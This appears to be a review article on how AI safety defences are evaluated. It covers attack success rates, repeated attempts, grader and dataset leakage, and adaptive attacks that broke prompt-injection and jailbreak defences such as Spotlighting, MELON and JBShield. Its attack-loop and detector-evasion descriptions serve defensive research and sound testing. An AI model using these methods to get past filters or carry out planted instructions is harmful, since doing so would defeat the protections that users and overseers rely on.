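# Evaluation leakage and independent grading in tests of AI safety defences

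## What is being tested, and who takes part in the test

A safety defence for a language model is any measure that developers use to stop the model from giving harmful help or obeying instructions that an outsider has planted in the text it reads. Some defences change the model itself by training it to refuse harmful requests, or by training it on attacks so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training). Others leave the model unchanged and add something around it, such as a standing instruction before every conversation or a filter on its input or output. Researchers usually judge a defence by attacking it. They report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack worked, and take a low rate as evidence that the defence is strong.

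The quality of that evidence depends on where the attacks, the test requests and the grading came from. If developers tuned the defence on the same attacks, requests or grader later used to produce the score, the rate can come out low for reasons that will not apply to other attackers. Evaluation leakage is the general name for cases where some part of the final test also shaped the defence.

The attacks come in two kinds. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls this agent hijacking. An agent is a language model that can operate tools such as a mailbox or a browser.

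### The four parties

A test has a defence, an attacker, a benchmark and a grader. The defence protects a target model, and each result applies to that pair. The attacker may be a person, a search program or another language model. Its important properties are its access (whether it sees the model's inner workings or only its answers), its feedback (whether it learns that a try worked) and the number of tries it gets. The benchmark supplies the harmful requests or the planted tasks. The grader decides whether each attack worked, and it can be a trained classifier, a prompted language model (often called a judge), a program that checks the outcome or a person.

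Three benchmarks from 2024 come up throughout this literature, and researchers still use them:

- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), is a set of 510 harmful behaviours with a classifier to grade the answers.
- StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden requests and a grader that scores how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful aims.
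- AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and combines them with planted tasks into 629 security cases.

The May 2026 paper *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four settings.

### From request to score

Take one request from HarmBench's cybercrime category. The attacker receives it and turns it into one or more test cases, which are inputs designed to bring out the behaviour. The target model, with its defence in place, then answers each test case with up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Mazeika and colleagues fixed this length because they found that changing it could move the ASR by up to 30% under older graders that searched for set phrases. Finally the classifier reads the answer alongside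 the original request and returns 1 if the model showed the behaviour and 0 if it did not. The ASR is the average of these verdicts:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the original request, xᵢ is one of N test cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is the grader's verdict.

The grader is thus part of the formula, and its rule for success settles what the number is about. HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to help, even if the code it wrote contains mistakes, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure the safety measures separately from the model's skill. StrongREJECT has a stricter rule. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets the average of two marks between 0 and 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing:

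score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A willing but clumsy answer can count as a full success on HarmBench and score low on StrongREJECT, even when both graders apply their own rules correctly. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) write the attack success rate (ASR) as a function of the grader. When they gave two graders the same answers, the graders disagreed on more than 5% of the verdicts in 22 of 25 attack categories.

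Each AgentDojo test case combines two tasks. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of a day's appointments, while the attacker has planted another task in the data, such as sending a security code to an outside address. After the run, a program checks the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account to see whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a language-model grader because planted instructions that fool the agent might also fool the grader.

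### Why the number of attempts matters

In jailbreak tests, the "attack success rate" is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Each goal counts once, though a study may allow only one try at it or count it as achieved if any of several hundred tries succeeds.

Suppose that an attack on a given request has probability p of working on each try, and that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one works with probability

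1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, 63% in a hundred and 98% in four hundred. A developer could say that this defence stops 99% of attempts and a critic could say that it fails on 98% of requests, and both would be right if the attacker gets four hundred tries at each request.

Published comparisons have mixed the two ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The new method was scored on the highest-scoring of 392 answers per request, and the older one on a single answer. To isolate the effect of the counting rule, Chouldechova and colleagues gave 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model, without any jailbreak. They drew 50 answers to each at a high randomness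 setting, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as harmful. The original study had reported 31% for a single try without a jailbreak and 88% for its best jailbreak. The graders differed, and many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful (some are innocent questions about dating apps), so the 83% is a poor measure of danger, but it does show how much of a reported rate can come from repetition.

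The formula holds for one request at a time, and an average p can mislead. Imagine a benchmark of 100 requests on which an attack has a one-try ASR of 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of breaking, 400 tries break about 98 of them. If one request always breaks and the other 99 never do, 400 tries still break one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1, to the success chances of the different requests. For a large number of tries N their model gives

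ASR at N tries ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α come from the fitted curve, and α is small when many requests sit close to zero. From 100 tries per request they predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious shortcut, which puts each request's observed success rate into the simple formula, missed by 12.04 points. One reason is easy to see: the shortcut treats a request that survived 100 tries as unbreakable.

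Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of tries increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, an attack based on random variations of the request did worse than a trained attack generator on a single try. By 15 tries it had overtaken the generator, and at 1,000 tries its success rate was about 93%, compared with about 75% for the generator. Testing a defence only against the attack that does better on one try therefore leaves out the attack that would be more successful over many tries.

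Repeating attacks on agents also raised the average success rate, from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary of the government post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one false success in 400 harmless answers about 98% of the time. Measuring an attack success rate (ASR) over many tries therefore requires a more accurate grader than measuring it over one.

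### Attacks that do not succeed twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests that repeated the same harmful requests under five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices). At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of requests, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and compliance when the seed changed. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% still flipped. For one model, Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature 0 came from inconsistent grading alone.

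Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, started from a similar problem. A method with a published attack success rate (ASR) of 80% against a closed model gave them a jailbreak that worked in only 5 of 10 repeats against their own open model. They then counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, and the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so they attributed it to randomness in the judge. The exact figures deserve some caution because the main text gives the size of the prompt set as 10, so that one changed verdict moves the ASR by ten points, while the appendix gives it as 1,000. The results also come only from open-weight target models with fairly light safety training.

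A test can count an attack as successful if any try works or only if every try works, and the two rules can give very different results. An attack with a 50% chance per try has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. For a jailbreak, the first figure is usually closer to the risk, since someone who wants harmful help needs it only once. An attacker who plants one email and cannot watch the result has something closer to a single try. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) draws ten answers to every attack input and reports both the average score, as the attack's strength, and the best score, as its success.

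### What "this defence generalises" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least five claims, each of which needs its own test.

The mildest claim is that the defence also works on new requests under the same attacks. To allow a test of this, HarmBench permits developers to tune on 100 of its behaviours, but not on the other 410 or anything that means the same.

A stronger claim is that a defence works against new families of attacks, meaning groups of attacks that share a method or a source. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model against one search-based attack, that attack's success rate was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped against every attack they tried, but it helped less against some, especially those unlike the attack used in training.

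A defence may also have to face new attackers who know how it works and design their attack around it (an adaptive attack). A fixed list of attacks cannot show whether a defence would withstand an adaptive attack because, as Debenedetti and colleagues remark, it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack.

Defences can also be tested in new domains, since one that protects an agent sorting office email may do worse when the agent handles bank transfers. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* treats its 13 models in four AgentDojo settings as 52 separate combinations, which allows for different results in different settings.

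Lastly, the claim may be about new target models, as when a company puts a filter developed for one model in front of another. The closest evidence is about attacks rather than filters. Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 attack inputs on 20 open-weight models and compared every pair. For every pair of models that represented ordinary text in highly similar ways, an attack's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Results varied among dissimilar pairs. A test on one model is therefore probably a fair guide to closely related models, but a much poorer guide to a model from another family.

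### What the parties can share

The four parties are nominally separate but often overlap. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak method as a procedure that takes three inputs for developing the attack: a model, a set of requests and a judge. Any of these may also be used in the final test. Developers of a defence are in much the same position, but they also need attacks to develop it against. The table gives the usual direction of the bias.

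| Part of the final test | If the defence's developers also used it | If the attacker also used it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | ASR too low for new attacks | No bias: the attacks are the attacker's own |
| Requests | ASR too low for new requests | ASR too high for new requests |
| Grader | ASR too low: the defence looks safer than it is | ASR too high: the defence can look worse than it is |
| Repeated access to scores | ASR too low: developers keep the version that happened to score best | ASR too high: the attacker keeps the tries that happened to score best |

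The leak in the grader row biases the test through the grader's mistakes. Developers who tune a defence until the grader passes its answers will also keep harmful answers that the grader misses. An attacker who searches for harmful verdicts will collect harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags, which are useless to a real attacker seeking harmful help. By contrast, real attackers can know the defence, so an attack that exploits this knowledge makes the test harder without biasing it.

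The size of the attacker's advantage depends on how similar the two graders are. In the study with 392 answers per request, the attacker picked its best answer with its own scorer. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this with letting the final judge pick, and the ASR differed only modestly. But the original study had trained its scorer in the same way as its judge, on different data from the same source, so the comparison provides little evidence about an unrelated grader. Connections between graders are easy to overlook. For example, Souly and colleagues trained the downloadable version of the StrongREJECT grader on about 15,000 answers labelled by their own prompted grader, and about 11,000 of those answers came from HarmBench's authors.

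If attackers and defenders both tune to one grader, they bias its scores in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel. A popular benchmark can encourage this. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) praises HarmBench for letting researchers develop attacks and defences side by side. Mazeika and colleagues hoped for the same thing, but warned that it puts the metric under pressure from both sides. They had found several earlier papers that scored a method on the metric it had optimised, which they said "can lead to substantial gaming". They called for graders that nobody had used in development.

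## Fixed attack sets and attacks adapted to the defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to run it against a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks collected before the test. This needs few resources, is repeatable, and gives every defence the same inputs. However, a defence can have a very low attack success rate (ASR) on a static set and still fail as soon as an attacker adjusts to it.

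AgentDojo supplies a standard attack of this sort, a template into which the tester inserts the planted task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried the template on GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, and it succeeded in 0% of cases. A search program that kept revising its attacks based on earlier results succeeded in 75%. The template also scored 0% against seven defences added to the same model, so it could not show whether any of them helped.

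### Why known attacks produce low rates

Each attack on a fixed list worked against some model when it was published. Developers of later models and defences can train on the list and design around it. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Such a classifier learns whatever separates the two groups, which may be a turn of phrase or a layout that a new attack need not have.

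In most uses of machine learning, partial success is useful. A translation program that handles nine sentences in ten is useful because nobody is choosing sentences to make it fail. An attacker looks for the inputs that a defence handles badly, so a defence that does well on average over known cases gives little protection against such an attacker.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) added one paragraph to the instructions of three commercial models, telling them to trust the main part of an input over later additions that contradicted it. Over six scenarios the ASR fell from 41% to 26%, but the protection was uneven. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, successes fell from 13 out of 45 and 10 out of 45 to zero. In a scenario where the attacker tried to extract a previous user's password, they stayed at 18 out of 45. If the test set had contained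 only the false-authority attacks, the added paragraph would have appeared to stop every attack.

A list of attacks collected on one system is also a weak test of another, because attacks often fail to transfer. Jain and colleagues took 62 attack sequences that had succeeded against one of the three models and replayed them, unchanged, against all three. The sequences succeeded again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, and in 12% of trials on the other two. Transfer also depended heavily on the direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

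### The adaptive loop

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered these problems first. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images and showed that an attacker could fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) later broke other published defences, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Training on a fixed collection of manipulated images failed as a defence. Training that kept searching for new manipulations did better, though only against the kinds it searched for. Nasr and colleagues think that researchers working on language models have forgotten these lessons and now test defences less thoroughly than image researchers did a decade ago. They add that testing is harder for language models because skilled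 people still often attack them more successfully than programs do, whereas programs using little computation found attacks on image classifiers better than any person could.

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have long done. The tester then decides whether the attacker also sees the model's parameters and internal states (white-box access) or only its outputs (black-box access). Black-box access sometimes includes the probabilities the model gave to each possible word.

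The attack itself is a loop with four steps. Suppose that the attacker wants an office agent to send an email to an outside address:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score: it runs them against the defended system and rates how close each came to getting the email sent.
3. Select: it keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: it changes its candidates, or its way of producing them, and starts again.

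The second step matters because, if the only feedback is success or failure, an attacker whose first hundred attempts all fail learns almost nothing about which came closest. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their search program the agent's written output and a score from 1 to 10 assigned by a separate language model.

Prompt injection adds a complication, since the attacker usually cannot see the user's request or the private data in advance. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report by Google DeepMind, write the attacker's ideal input as

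x* = the x that maximises E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data, x is the planted text and M is the agent's output. A equals 1 if that output would send the data to the attacker in the right form, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over requests and data that the attacker has never seen. In practice, the attacker tunes x on invented examples and the evaluator measures success on different examples, so attacks that work only on the ones used for tuning do not raise the ASR.

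### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, applied this loop to 12 recent defences. Nasr and colleagues posted the work in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting: Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a standing instruction that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks.
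- Training: Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore planted instructions.
- Filtering: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor try to recognise attacks before they do harm.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key and treats the input as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again.

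There were also four kinds of attacker. The gradient attack, used only on RPO, needed white-box access. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model had 32 sessions of five attempts at each test case, and training on the scores improved it between sessions. The model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new candidates from earlier ones, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth attacker was over 500 people in an online competition.

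For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They then checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated graders can be fooled too.

The table gives their AgentDojo results on 80 attack cases from the office, Slack and travel settings. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, where it was MetaSecAlign, a further-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The median number of queries covers only the cases in which the search succeeded.

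| Defence | ASR, fixed template | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
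| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% | – |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. The other four defences faced different tests. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a different task. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

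Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, compared with more than 95% for their own attacks. But the 1% comes from Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which was already trained against planted instructions. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the fixed attack gave little reason to think that Spotlighting helped. The figure of more than 95% does not hold for GPT-5 Mini, where their search succeeded 47% and 69% of the time.

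That 47% also seems to conflict with the conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness, since the same search reached 75% without Spotlighting. But the search ran only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

### The human competition

The competition had 40 challenges, 10 models, five defences and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an input, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was in place. A program checked whether they had succeeded, and human judges heard appeals. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

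Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 combinations of defence and model that both had attacked. The program succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded on each of the 29. However, this compares a single run of the program with the best result from a crowd. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, roughly two more combinations than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A skilled person and the program were therefore about level. The crowd's 100% measures what a large and varied group can find, which may be closer to what a popular product faces on the open internet.

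The competition's appendix reports a different measure, the share of all submissions that succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. MELON looks strong by that measure, but people still broke it. The appendix also lists a 0.0% success rate against MELON for Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended reasoning, which seems to conflict with the claim that people succeeded everywhere. This may be due to rounding or to a difference in the rules. The competition required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's, and the main comparison did not.

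### How much comes from adapting

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a fixed attack set allows, and often uses a stronger method. Some of the gap in success rates between adaptive and fixed attacks could come from these advantages rather than from adapting to the defence. A few experiments help to separate these effects.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection on two small open models, using 100 cases and white-box access. Without a defence, plain planted instructions worked 56% of the time on an agent built on Vicuna 7B and 9% of the time on one built on Llama 3 8B. The defences reduced these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. Attacks adapted to the defence all succeeded more than 50% of the time.

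That comparison changes two things at once, because the adaptive attacks also contained text that an optimisation program had tuned to control the agent. For two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues tried the tuned text on its own too, without fitting it to the defence:

| Defence | Agent | ASR, tuned but not adapted | ASR, tuned and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking text that looks statistically odd | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
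| Blocking text that looks statistically odd | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording the untrusted text | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording the untrusted text | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Adaptation accounts for 26 to 52 percentage points here. A detector in the same study, trained to recognise prompt injections, caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% or 10% of the adapted ones, depending on the agent. The models are old and small, and the attacker could see everything, so the numbers probably do not apply to commercial systems, and the comparison within each row is more useful than the totals.

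Jain and colleagues separated adaptation from repetition. In their tests, which they call battles, a language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers what has happened so far, and the defending model starts afresh each time. They ran 945 battles over 21 scenarios. Counting only the first round, the ASR was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0% for GPT-5.4 and 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By round 15 it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. (The abstract in the ICML listing by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

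Repetition alone could explain part of this, since 15 independent tries at 1% give a 14% chance of at least one success. To test this, Jain and colleagues gave two sets of attackers 15 attempts per battle in three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while those that could not succeeded in none. Two of the 13 are doubtful, because the defending model had approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 against none is still a large difference. The defending model's lack of memory also helped the attacker. In a separate experiment, letting it remember earlier rounds cut the ASR from 57% to 31%.

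Knowing the defence's design can also help an attacker. The search attack on MELON reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence, and 95% when the attacker had the MELON paper and its implementation details.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, used knowledge of how the JBShield detector works to attack it. JBShield flags an input only if two signals inside the model are both strong, so an attacker needs to weaken only one. The detector's reported attack success rate (ASR) was 0% in some settings. An attack built around this weakness averaged 46% over five settings on Llama 3 8B and reached 53% in the strongest. Recalibrating the detector did not fix the problem.

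### How large a budget to allow

Nasr and colleagues set no firm limit on computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all. They left the question of how much computing power it takes to break one for later work. Drawing on computer security, they argue that a defence is not secure in the way a good cipher is if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

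One can object that most attackers will never spend that much. A defence that makes an attack cost more than it brings in may be adequate, even if a well-funded laboratory can break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests with a fixed number of queries, which treat all attacks as equal in effort, however much computing power each one took. It proposes risk-compute curves, which plot the risk of a successful attack against the computing power spent. In tests of ten models, larger models resisted gradient attacks better than smaller ones but were not much better against templates that take little computing power. Within a single model, the computing power needed for an attack varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm.

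The objection is weaker for the AgentDojo results than it first appears, because those attacks did not need an unlimited budget. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46, but a program can easily send 46 queries. Other attacks in the same study needed far more resources. As originally published, the gradient attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all. The reinforcement learning attack needed a capable model with no safety training, which few outsiders have.

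The assumption about feedback is more doubtful. The search program saw each filter's confidence score and whether the filter had raised an alarm, and competition participants could watch the agent reason. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant gets none of this feedback, though an attacker with an account on the same product may be able to practise privately and see much of it. The description of a realistic test should therefore include what the attacker could see as well as how many tries it had.

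The cost per target also depends on how often an attacker can reuse an attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for robustness research, counts queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and records the resources used to find an attack separately from those used to sample answers with it. If an attack costs F to find and s to send, using it on n people costs F/n + s each. A $1,000 search is expensive for an attack on one person, but it costs only ten cents per person when the attack is sent to 10,000 people. Shi and colleagues concentrate on reusable attacks for this reason. They also accept that, without general guarantees, most security measures work by making attacks harder and more expensive.

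If that is the aim, evaluators should measure the increase. Derya and Sunar do this for the detector they propose in place of JBShield. Their best attack on it, made with full knowledge of the design, had an ASR of 7% and used 13 times as much computing. But they designed both the detector and the attack, and someone else might find an attack that needs less.

### Casual attackers and comparisons between defences

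Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. The fixed template is a reasonable stand-in for someone who copies a known attack, and the filters differ widely in how well they stop it. PIGuard cut the template's attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 0%, while PromptGuard cut it only to 26%. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. A low success rate for a fixed attack can therefore support a modest claim about copied attacks, provided the developer also reports how the filter affects normal use.

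As Nasr and colleagues say, the 12 defences cannot be ranked by their adaptive ASRs. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks, models, attackers and definitions of success differ. RPO's 98% on harmful requests, for example, is not comparable with MetaSecAlign's 96% on planted tasks. Rows in the AgentDojo table are easier to compare because they share an attack program and mostly the same tasks. However, Protect AI's row leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible, and small differences between rows are unreliable because they come from single runs of the search.

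### When an attack fails

A failed attack may show only that the attacker was not good enough. In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, the ASR depended heavily on the attacking model. Depending on the defending model, it was between 3% and 7% with GPT-5.4 as the attacker and between 14% and 21% with Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who had tried only GPT-5.4 would have reported that the systems were much safer. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single attacker, but they used three times as many battles.

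GPT-5 Mini's results in the AgentDojo table raise the same difficulty. Nasr and colleagues believe attacks would also reach high success rates against this model with a bigger search budget, for example by running many searches in parallel. They did not test this, and most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The model may be harder to attack, or this search method may work poorly on it. The 47% attack success rate with Spotlighting is best read as a lower bound on what attackers can achieve.

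In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), software developer Simon Willison (simonw) wrote that the results made him doubt that reliable defences will arrive soon. He favours Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which limits the damage if a defence fails. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally.

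Nasr and colleagues also left out defences in which the agent settles its plan of action before it reads any untrusted text, so that planted instructions cannot add a step. In most of the chosen test cases, the attacks were bound to fail against such agents, so running them would have shown nothing. The case for these agents' safety comes from their design and does not depend on how hard an evaluator has tried to break them. However, an agent that plans everything in advance cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as carrying out the instructions in an email from the user's manager.

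## Test data that resembles the training data

A filter can pass its test and then miss new attacks even when no attacker has adapted to it. One common reason is that the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to detect attacks, using a collection of long role-play jailbreaks as the attacks and an archive of office emails as the harmless text. The classifier could separate the two perfectly by looking for email signatures, without learning anything about attacks. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the texts for testing, this shortcut works as well in the test as in training, because the test emails have signatures too. But the classifier would miss instructions that an attacker planted in an email with a signature.

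Format, length, source and topic can all reveal which dataset an example came from. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the released examples of one jailbreak family all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string added at the end. A random split would put that request in both the training and test data. The study built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

Labels can also create shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined training data for guard models, which check whether an answer is harmful. In one dataset, none of the answers worded like refusals were harmful, and in another, 0.58% were. Starting harmful answers with a refusal phrase changed some verdicts from harmful to harmless in all seven guard models with reported results. Test examples from the same datasets would rarely reveal this.

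In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on examples from the same collections that had not been used in training. But probes trained on the harmful requests in ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 7.5% of those in HarmBench, another collection, across the language models tested.

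Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of the requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless questions, but at most 17% once the questions were reworded. The first set was a harsh test because its questions were near-copies of the training requests, but a probe that had learned to recognise harm should pass it. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original within-collection test, so that test did not require any grasp of meaning.

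### Leaving out a whole dataset

The obvious remedy is to test a filter on a dataset that contributed nothing to its training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and harmless material such as the Enron company's emails. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, which left 17. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so in those 11 any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

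The main classifier was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. Its inputs were the activations of a language model at the end of the user's message. Fomin compared two ways of testing it. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the score for dataset i is

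LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all the others, and M is a measure such as accuracy. The tester repeats this for every dataset.

The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
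|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the classifier puts 8.8% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%. Official test sets did not reveal the problem either, because they share their source with the training data. The Llama classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on the official test sets of six datasets.

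The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On one mixed collection, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when Fomin left the whole collection out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. When each dataset was left out, the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests but 42.8% of HarmBench's. It also caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool outputs, whereas the classifier built on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. A developer therefore cannot use the average to predict how a filter will do on a particular new source.

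Some details of the method affect the size of the gap. Datasets with only one label cannot have an AUC of their own, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. The best cut-off between attack and harmless varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, and part of the fall in AUC may come from mixing scores on such different scales. Other choices probably made the left-out results look slightly too good. About 10.5% of the texts had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them harmless, and Fomin picked the layer of activations for most models by its left-out accuracy, which is itself a small leak. The one-label datasets do not explain everything. On five of the six mixed datasets the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on average. (The sixth, which is 95% attacks, would raise the average to 41.1.)

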